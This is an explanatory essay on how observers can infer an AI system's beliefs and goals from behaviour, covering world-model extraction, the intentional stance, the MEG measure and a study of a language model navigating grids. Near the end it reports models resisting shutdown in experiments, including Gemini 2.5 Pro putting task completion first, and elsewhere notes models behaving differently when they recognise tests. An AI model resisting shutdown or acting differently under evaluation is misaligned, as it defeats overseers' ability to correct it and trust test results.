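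Assuming that the observer knows the AI's goal is also unrealistic. The AI may have learned to pursue its own notion of health, which usually agrees with the measurement that the doctors use. If the observer knows nothing about how well the two agree, they can't infer anything from the AI's behaviour in the old hospital about which treatment it will prefer in the new one. The observer can set some limits if, for every combination of treatment and blood pressure, at least 90% of the patients that the doctors call healthy are also healthy by the AI's notion. The AI could then believe that treatment 1 was worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.64, compared with 0.4 when the observer knew its goal exactly.

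Some beliefs remain hidden even when the environment stays the same. Suppose that treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 fails for 40%. Choosing treatment 1 harms 40% of patients if these are the same people, since they would have done well on treatment 0, but it harms nobody if they are entirely different people. An observer who sees only these success rates cannot tell which of the two a grounded AI believes. In a similar result about fairness, Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour can never show that it thinks a patient would have done better or worse as a member of another group.

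### Extracting a world model from a policy

An observer can learn much more about an agent by giving it many different goals than by watching it pursue a single one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment. They also give a procedure for extracting that model from the policy.

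Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, which opens 30% of the time, and can always come back to try again. An observer who doesn't know this probability tells the robot to push the door ten times and aim for one of two outcomes, that it opens at most $r$ times or that it opens more than $r$ times. The robot has to start with a different action for each outcome, such as turning left or right, so the observer can see which one it is aiming for. The robot can't change the door's chance of opening, so it should aim for the more likely outcome.

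The observer repeats this for each $r$ from 0 to 10. The door has about a 62% chance of opening more than twice and about a 35% chance of opening more than three times, so the robot aims for "more than $r$" when $r$ is 2 or less, and for "at most $r$" from 3 onwards. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 30, which would narrow the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. By doing the same for every state, action and result, the observer can build a complete table of what each action leads to, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

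Real agents are not perfect, so the theorem allows for failure. Let $n$ be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be its failure rate, which means that it reaches each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another and $\hat P$ is the extracted estimate, then

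$$|\hat P - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one ($\delta = 0.9$) would allow an equally accurate estimate if it could handle sequences about nine times as long. Relative to the true probability, the estimate is much worse for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound on the error for the better agent would be about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned how likely an unusual accident is.

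The theorem requires a finite environment whose probabilities don't change and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about $\delta$. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents could handle longer sequences.

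Richens and colleagues also prove that the sequences are essential, because nobody can learn anything about these probabilities from an agent that is perfect at reaching goals in the next step but has no ability beyond that. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but not how likely the action is to succeed.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

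An agent that chooses at random has an easy way to avoid learning. If it tossed a coin to decide which alternative to aim for, it would still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 1/2. The observer records which alternative the agent chooses more often for each $r$, and looks for the point at which this changes. With goals of up to $2n+1$ subgoals, the error is at most

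$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the door, with $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the new bound is about 0.07. The original bound for an agent that doesn't randomise and can handle sequences of the same length is about 0.05. The new bound grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1/2.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The observer could ask the robot to choose between the door opening on one push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. The chance of one opening is 0.3, while the chance of the door staying shut is 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 for three pushes and 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 for four. A perfect robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the probability of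 the door opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. A robot that can't see whether the door has opened must still choose the more likely alternative, and may succeed without ever finding out. To do this reliably, it must know how likely the door is to open. If its goals were about its observations instead, and every state looked the same, it could perform perfectly without knowing anything about doors. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the robot had to be quick, because in the proof it can wander at random until it reaches the door.

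### How far the ambiguity narrows

The extraction procedure recovers beliefs only if the observer already knows what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the robot values success by opening the door three times as much as success by leaving it shut. Given a choice between one opening and one failure to open, it will choose the opening, because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 is more than 0.7. The observer will wrongly infer that the door opens more than half the time, just as someone watching Ruth might infer that she expects dry weather.

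The theorem excludes this robot because it succeeds 30% of the time when it could have succeeded 70%. Its failure rate relative to the best possible is therefore at least 57%, and at that rate the bound allows for a larger error. Requiring competence largely replaces Savage's assumption that money is worth the same in every state. It is a better assumption because an engineer can check it by counting successes, at least when the best possible success rate is known.

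The theorem also concerns the true probabilities, not the agent's beliefs. A mouse with a wrong map would fail too often for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model, right or wrong, if we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. But nobody can check this assumption by counting successes, so the robot that likes open doors would again be mistaken for one with a false belief.

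We couldn't predict what the medical AI will do from an extracted world model either. Models A and B predict the same outcomes for each treatment in the original hospital, so the procedure would return the same table for both. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, a table of each action's outcomes may not show which of two things that change together causes the other. An agent can be excellent at reaching every goal in its old environment without knowing this.

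Tests in other environments can provide the missing information. If researchers gave some patients the second drug and let the AI learn from the results, they would know how it responds. Bellot and colleagues prove that such tests also narrow down what an AI might do in a new environment that only partly resembles the tested ones. For instance, a test that held blood pressure at 1 would help predict what the AI would do if a drug changed both blood pressure and heart rate. But varied environments can't distinguish the reversed chess player from the player who wants to win, because the two make the same moves in every position. Tests are also less informative about a language model that recognises them, because it may behave differently when it is being tested.

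Looking inside an agent could distinguish some cases that behaviour can't. Researchers might find the medical AI's internal representation of blood pressure, set it to 1 and see which treatment it prefers. But the AI might take a blood pressure of 1 as a sign that the patient was of type 1 or 4, and it would prefer treatment 1 for those patients under either model. To tell model A from model B, the researchers would have to make the AI represent blood pressure as held at 1 by a drug.

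Some methods train a separate program to read a world model from an agent's internal activity. Richens and colleagues also object that it may be unclear whether the agent contained the model or the program learned it during training. However, these methods can find knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, which Richens and colleagues' own procedure may miss.

The same kind of inspection would settle the case of Ruth and Tom if they were machines that stored probabilities and values separately. Researchers could check whether each machine stored a probability of 0.5 and a value of 3, or a probability of 0.75 and a value of 1. But a betting program might have learned to count dry-weather winnings three times as heavily as rainy-weather winnings. It would place the same bets but store only the number 3, so inspecting it would not show how much of that weight was belief and how much was preference.

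## When an artificial system can be said to have goals

An observer can predict all the betting program's bets by treating it as either Ruth or Tom, even if nobody can separate its beliefs from its preferences. In Daniel Dennett's theory of mind, a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that an observer can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance.

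If Dennett was right, whether a machine has goals depends mostly on how well researchers can predict its behavior by assuming that it has them, which they can measure. Critics reply that such measurements reflect the observer's choices as much as the machine, or that a machine could behave exactly as if it had goals without wanting anything.

### The intentional stance

Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* summarises two stances that Dennett contrasted with the intentional stance. From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the observer predicts it from how the designers meant the system to work. Someone playing against a chess computer can rarely use either, because they can't trace the currents in its circuits and may know nothing about its program. They can still take the intentional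 stance, by assuming that the computer wants to win and working out which move would help it.

Dennett thought this assumption picks out a real pattern. He imagined a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth, and an Earthling who overhears a woman on the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, which it would have to redo if the husband took another road or went to another shop. The Earthling's prediction would stay the same. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

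The theory may seem to give goals to almost anything, since Dennett accepted that we can describe a thermostat as closing its switch because it wants the room to be at 65 degrees. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single physiological mechanism is likely to cover all of this behaviour and nothing else. The description "it is looking for food" does cover exactly this behaviour, and it lets us make predictions that we otherwise could not. A thermostat fails this condition because a single mechanism, a metal strip that bends as it cools, explains everything it does.

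The case for goals is stronger for language models than for thermostats. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that when a model makes up a new name and uses it to refer to something, this is easier to explain by beliefs, desires and intentions than by the details of how the model works. For a follower of Dennett, that is direct evidence that the model has such states. But an explanation that works in one conversation may not work in the next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats whether a model has robust dispositions to act as a key question in deciding whether it has beliefs and desires. This test is hard to pass for models that rank countries differently in a news article and in a video script. Whether models have desires could also matter morally, since on one influential account, harming someone means frustrating their desires.

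*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum essay, proposes that people stop arguing about whether AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one. They need a measure to answer that question.

### Putting a number on it

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The observer supplies a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and shows which ones influence which others. The observer also specifies which variables are the agent's decisions and proposes a utility function $U$. MEG measures how much better $U$ predicts those decisions than random guessing does.

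Real agents make mistakes, so it would be unfair to assume that an agent with this utility function always chooses the best option. For each level of expected utility that the agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of all these policies, the score of the agent's actual policy $\pi$ is

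$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

where $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent can observe when it makes the decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. When there is only one decision, each policy in $\Pi_U$ chooses an option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal.

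Suppose a mouse at a fork can smell which side the cheese is on, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse takes the cheese side 80% of the time, the best value of $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, since $2/(2+\tfrac12) = 0.8$. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

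| How often the mouse takes the cheese side | Best $\beta$ | Average log-probability | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $\infty$ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | $-\infty$ | 0 | 0.69 |

The score is the average evidence each choice gives that the mouse is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. After ten forks, the evidence typically favours the goal by about 7 to 1 for the mouse that takes the cheese side 80% of the time, and by 1,024 to 1 for the mouse that always takes it.

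A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because consistent failure is also unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because $\beta$ halves to compensate. But the maximum score rises with the number of options, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. A mouse that always found the cheese among four arms would score $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

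### What the observer has to supply

The same behaviour can get very different scores depending on which goals the observer considers. A mouse that turns left at every fork finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for wanting cheese, but it scores 0.69 for wanting to be in the left arm.

The score depends just as much on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose another mouse always goes to the cheese when it is hungry and always avoids it when it is full, and is hungry half the time. An observer whose model leaves out hunger sees the mouse go each way equally often and gives it a score of 0, as if it had no goal. If the observer adds hunger to the model and lets the utility of cheese depend on it, the score rises to 0.69.

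MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that follow instructions. A language model that fetches a key or leaves it alone, depending on what it is told, will seem directed towards the key only if the observer's utility function can depend on the instruction.

If the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, every agent that doesn't act at random gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, including Shah's twitching robot. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. They prefer to score agents on their effects on the world.

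An observer with no particular goal in mind can use MEG to search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The best predictor isn't always the goal the agent was optimised for. In one simulation, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal area in the far corner while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square up to four, and each time scored a policy that was optimal for reaching it. The score for the true goal fell, because a bigger area is easier to reach by luck, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its movements better than the goal it had been given.

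MEG can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are connected to a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as highly for goals about that state as for goals about the outcome. For example, a mouse that wants to eat cheese will score at least as highly for the goal of being next to the cheese as for the goal of eating it.

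In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show that the intentional stance rules out little if the observer can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. An observer attributes a goal and an assumed environment together, and the attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would do better at achieving that goal in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For any deterministic system, some attribution even makes its behaviour better than every alternative, because the observer can always say that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it does anything else.

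McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent this way would ever be useful, and admit that their framework can't yet identify which attributions are better. Dennett's account needs such a ranking, because we can describe a system as having a goal even when the description doesn't help us predict what the system will do.

### In the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes only how well a formal model fits the system.

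Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are not very damaging to MEG. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, so MEG gives every mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes all behaviour equally goal-directed, since 0 is also the highest score available. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese. An observer can get that evidence by adding cheese to the maze.

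It is harder to say how specific a goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Swapping the cheese for bread would rule out some of the mouse's possible goals, but the observer could always divide the remaining ones more finely. The only obvious place to stop is where finer distinctions no longer affect any prediction the observer cares about.

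MEG's causal models describe one agent in an environment that doesn't reason about it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just hasn't smelled the cheese. Game theory has methods for analysing such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation when measuring goal-directedness in AI agents that work in teams, but it doesn't show that these agents have no goals.

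Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. They also report an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then tried to train a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its raw parameters, but it did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. The evidence is weak, because sorting points into groups is a goal only in a loose sense, and anyone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it a few points to sort.

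One reply to Rajcic and Søgaard's overall argument is that a measure can be useful as long as researchers state its assumptions and apply it only where they hold. They discuss this reply and are sympathetic to it. Speed is also relative. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are objective once someone says which they mean.

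A MEG score is objective given its assumptions, as a speed is given a frame of reference. But physicists can convert a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track, while no rule converts a MEG score for one set of variables into a score for another. The score for the mouse that avoids cheese when full went from 0 to 0.69 when the observer added hunger, and no one could have worked out the second number from the first.

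Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how persistent behaviour develops, without first deciding what the agents want. This would be a useful addition, particularly for checking whether a system is safe. But researchers would still be making assumptions when they chose what to simulate and what counted as persistence.

### Looking inside a language-model agent

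A low score can also mean that an agent is incompetent. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe, Tom Everitt and colleagues account for this by first measuring what an agent can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. Another approach is to find out what the agent believes about its surroundings and judge its actions by those beliefs.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The researchers generated 300 square grids, 7 to 15 squares wide and ranging from no inner walls to a full maze, and ran the model ten times on each.

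The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right. Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some grids.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
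| No door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |

The model handled the necessary subgoal almost perfectly, but useless keys also seemed to attract it. When there was no door, 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't completely override this association. On the grids with two paths, the model reached the goal slightly more often when there was no key (75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

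To find out what the model believed, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity. This network was correct about 70% of the time. Its maps usually marked the goal in the right area but spread it over several squares, and they showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, though, its best guess for the position of the model or the goal was off by less than two squares on average.

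Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against these maps. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. Of the mistakes on the real grid, 58% were correct moves on the decoded map. They infer that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This is a sensible way to separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals, but 58% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a mistaken move would fit the decoded map by chance. In open parts of a grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so chance could explain many of the matches. The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, which suggests that the model represented more about the grid than the small network could decode.

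Another decoder was used to test whether the model's activity encodes plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time from activity after the model had reasoned about the problem, and 42% of the time from activity before that reasoning. From the earlier activity, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues compare this with random guessing, which would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but paths through a grid are not random. If the model keeps going in the same direction 70% of the time, guessing a straight line in a random direction would get five moves right in $0.25 \times 0.7^4 \approx 6\%$ of cases. The evidence that the activity encodes the next move is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it encodes long plans.

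The study also leaves open whether the model uses the information decoded from its internal activity. Arghal and colleagues replaced that activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect.

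Even if the model used a map decoded from its activations, this would show only that the model represents the goal square's location. The prompt includes that location, and the model would presumably represent it even if instructed to avoid the square. To find a representation of the square as something to reach, researchers could give the model the same grid with instructions to reach the square or to avoid it, and look for what changes inside the model.

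### Logic, reward and wanting

Even if researchers found such a representation and it guided the model's moves, some philosophers would deny that the model wants to reach the square.

In *Machine wanting* (2013), McShea argues that wants are physical things, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. McShea concludes that a machine that only does logic would never want or care about anything. The premise is true, and a program on paper wants nothing. But the conclusion doesn't obviously apply to a computer, because running a program is a physical process that makes things happen.

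In line with his field theory, McShea thinks that a machine could want something if a larger structure contained and directed the part that produces its behaviour. He accepts that an ordinary computer could in principle simulate this containment, though he suspects that physical containment works better and may need new hardware. His view therefore allows for machines that want things, but rules out creating them by adding more inferences.

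A different theory makes it surprisingly easy for machines to have desires. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan defends the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's view that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, which means that representing it as having happened produces a learning signal. In the brain, this signal involves dopamine release. Pleasure and action normally accompany desire, but on this view they do not constitute it. In a 1991 experiment, people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they reported no pleasure from it, though they wouldn't do the same for salt water. To separate desire from action, Tan uses the philosopher Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who cannot move but long for sunshine and dread storms.

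Many reinforcement-learning systems have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts reward, and they learn from the difference between the predicted reward and the actual one. Tan concludes that such a system can plausibly have desires, even if it isn't conscious.

The reward theory and the intentional stance often disagree. The stance gives no basis for attributing desires to the Weather Watchers, because they never act. A chess program still plays to win after its training ends, and anyone can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. But it no longer produces a learning signal, so on the reward theory it would have lost that desire when training stopped, even though its play didn't change. Most language models would lose their desires in the same way before their public release.

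The network that was rewarded for finding cheese but headed for the top right corner of the maze is also a problem for a theory of desire based on reward. Treating the corner as the network's goal predicts where it will go next better than treating the cheese as its goal. The theory may explain how a system acquired its goals, but it is a poor guide to what those goals are.

### Goals without a struggle for survival

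Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that people expect AI systems to want things because every intelligent creature they have met evolved. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he points out that every living animal descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is the foundation of everything else that animals do. Training an AI system instead preserves whatever parameters perform well on its tasks, and nothing directly rewards the system for continuing to exist. By default, this produces what Drexler calls responsive agency, in which the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task. He compares training to breeding dogs or cattle, since in both cases people select for what they find useful or pleasing.

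Drexler makes an exception for what language models learn from human writing. The people who wrote it valued their lives and often sought power, and a model can reproduce these patterns when the context activates them. But he thinks such goals depend on particular training and design choices, and so are easier to change than an animal's drives.

In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version states that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct for systems that really act on final goals. But he denies that survival drives appear by default. This claim is more modest than the original title and easier to defend.

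The distinction between foundational and contingent goals is less sharp than he suggests. Young rats have to learn to look for food when they are hungry, so even an animal's most basic goals partly depend on what has happened to it. Learned goals are also not always easy to change, as Anthropic has found in trying to shape Claude's character. And a training process that doesn't reward survival itself can still favour systems that avoid interruption, if those systems finish more of their tasks.

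In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry builds on Drexler. He thinks we use the word "goal" for two unrelated things: the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. The salt experiment doesn't support this contrast, since the rats' interest in salt depended on the state of their bodies. If real goals had to stay the same in every context, animals would have very few.

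Drexler also argues that the burden of proof lies with those who think all sufficiently capable AI will develop dangerous goals of its own. He needs to show only that some highly capable systems can work without such goals. For example, some models could draw up plans, others could evaluate them, people could choose one, and further models could carry out limited tasks. This is a good argument against the claim that such goals are inevitable, but it doesn't tell us what any existing system will do. Its makers may have chosen a different design, so we have to test the system to find out.

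### Goals that people project

Goals may also be something people read into the world. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether goal-directedness is an objective property shared by everything with a goal, and gives three reasons for doubt. First, biologists seldom use the term, although they talk about functions constantly. Second, philosophers call very different things goal-directed, including growing embryos, migrating salmon, people writing articles and machines such as engines. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Third, psychologists have found that from an early age, people see purposes where there are none. Perhaps all these processes have in common only that they remind us of someone trying to do something.

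Okasha thinks a list of behavioural features such as persistence and plasticity will not solve this problem. A salmon may head for a stream that has dried up, and people often give up on their goals quite quickly. If goal-directedness is real, he thinks the most promising account is that the system contains a representation of its goal that helps produce the behaviour. This representation need not be conscious.

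He gives an example of what can go wrong without such a check. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to study the ground before they set off. Experiments suggest that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although an observer would naturally say that they plan a route. The intentional stance predicts the detour in normal surroundings, but someone who understood the rule could arrange lines to send the spider the wrong way.

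We might expect people to project goals onto language models, because the models write like people. On Okasha's account, Arghal and colleagues attempted the right kind of test, but their study lacks evidence that the representations helped to cause the behaviour. But a follower of Dennett could fairly reply that the spider also fails a more thorough behavioural test. An observer who had tried other arrangements of lines would have noticed the mistake of generalising from the spider's usual surroundings, without looking inside the spider.

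Okasha adds that we can treat something as a single agent only if its parts mostly work towards the same end, which matters for artificial systems as well. An ant infected with a parasite called the lancet liver fluke looks for food during the day like any other ant, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. No single goal explains everything the ant does. Drexler's arrangement of planners, evaluators and workers raises the same issue, since the whole arrangement might have a goal that no model in it has.

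### What a goal ascription has to specify

A claim that a system has a goal should be specific enough to be shown false. "GPT-OSS-20B wants to reach the goal square" is too vague, because it leaves out where and when the model wants this. We can write a better version using the results of Arghal and colleagues.

| What to specify | For GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|
| Environment | Fully visible text grids, 7 to 15 squares wide |
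| Context | The prompt tells it to reach the goal square |
| Assumed beliefs | Roughly where it and the goal are, with a vague idea of the walls |
| Range of prediction | Its next move, with 79% to 97% accuracy depending on grid size |

Arghal and colleagues found that language-model agents did badly on grids they could only partly see, so this attribution of goals doesn't extend to such grids. The attribution also needs a caveat about keys.

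An observer who ignores the environment could think that the network in the maze wanted cheese wherever the cheese was. The mouse that avoids cheese when full looks aimless if the observer leaves out the context.

An example adapted from McGregor and colleagues shows why attributing a goal to a system also requires specifying the beliefs it is assumed to have. A robot wants at least one distress message to get through. It has sent one, which it thinks had a 90% chance of arriving, and it can now send another on channel A or channel B. Channel A will work only if the first message arrived, and channel B only if it didn't. The robot should choose channel B, because a second message matters only if the first was lost. An observer who thought the robot wanted its next message to arrive would conclude that the robot believed the first one had probably failed. The observer would not have to attribute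 that belief to the robot if they had identified its goal correctly.

The range of situations that a goal ascription covers is the easiest part of it to forget. Saying that the models in the shutdown experiments wanted to survive predicts that they will resist whenever someone tries to shut them down. A narrower ascription for Gemini 2.5 Pro is that it tends to put finishing the task first when it still has answers to submit and has no instruction about shutdown. This correctly predicts that it will stop resisting once the answers are in. The narrower ascription makes no prediction about a model whose task never ends, so researchers would have to test such a model to find out what it would do.
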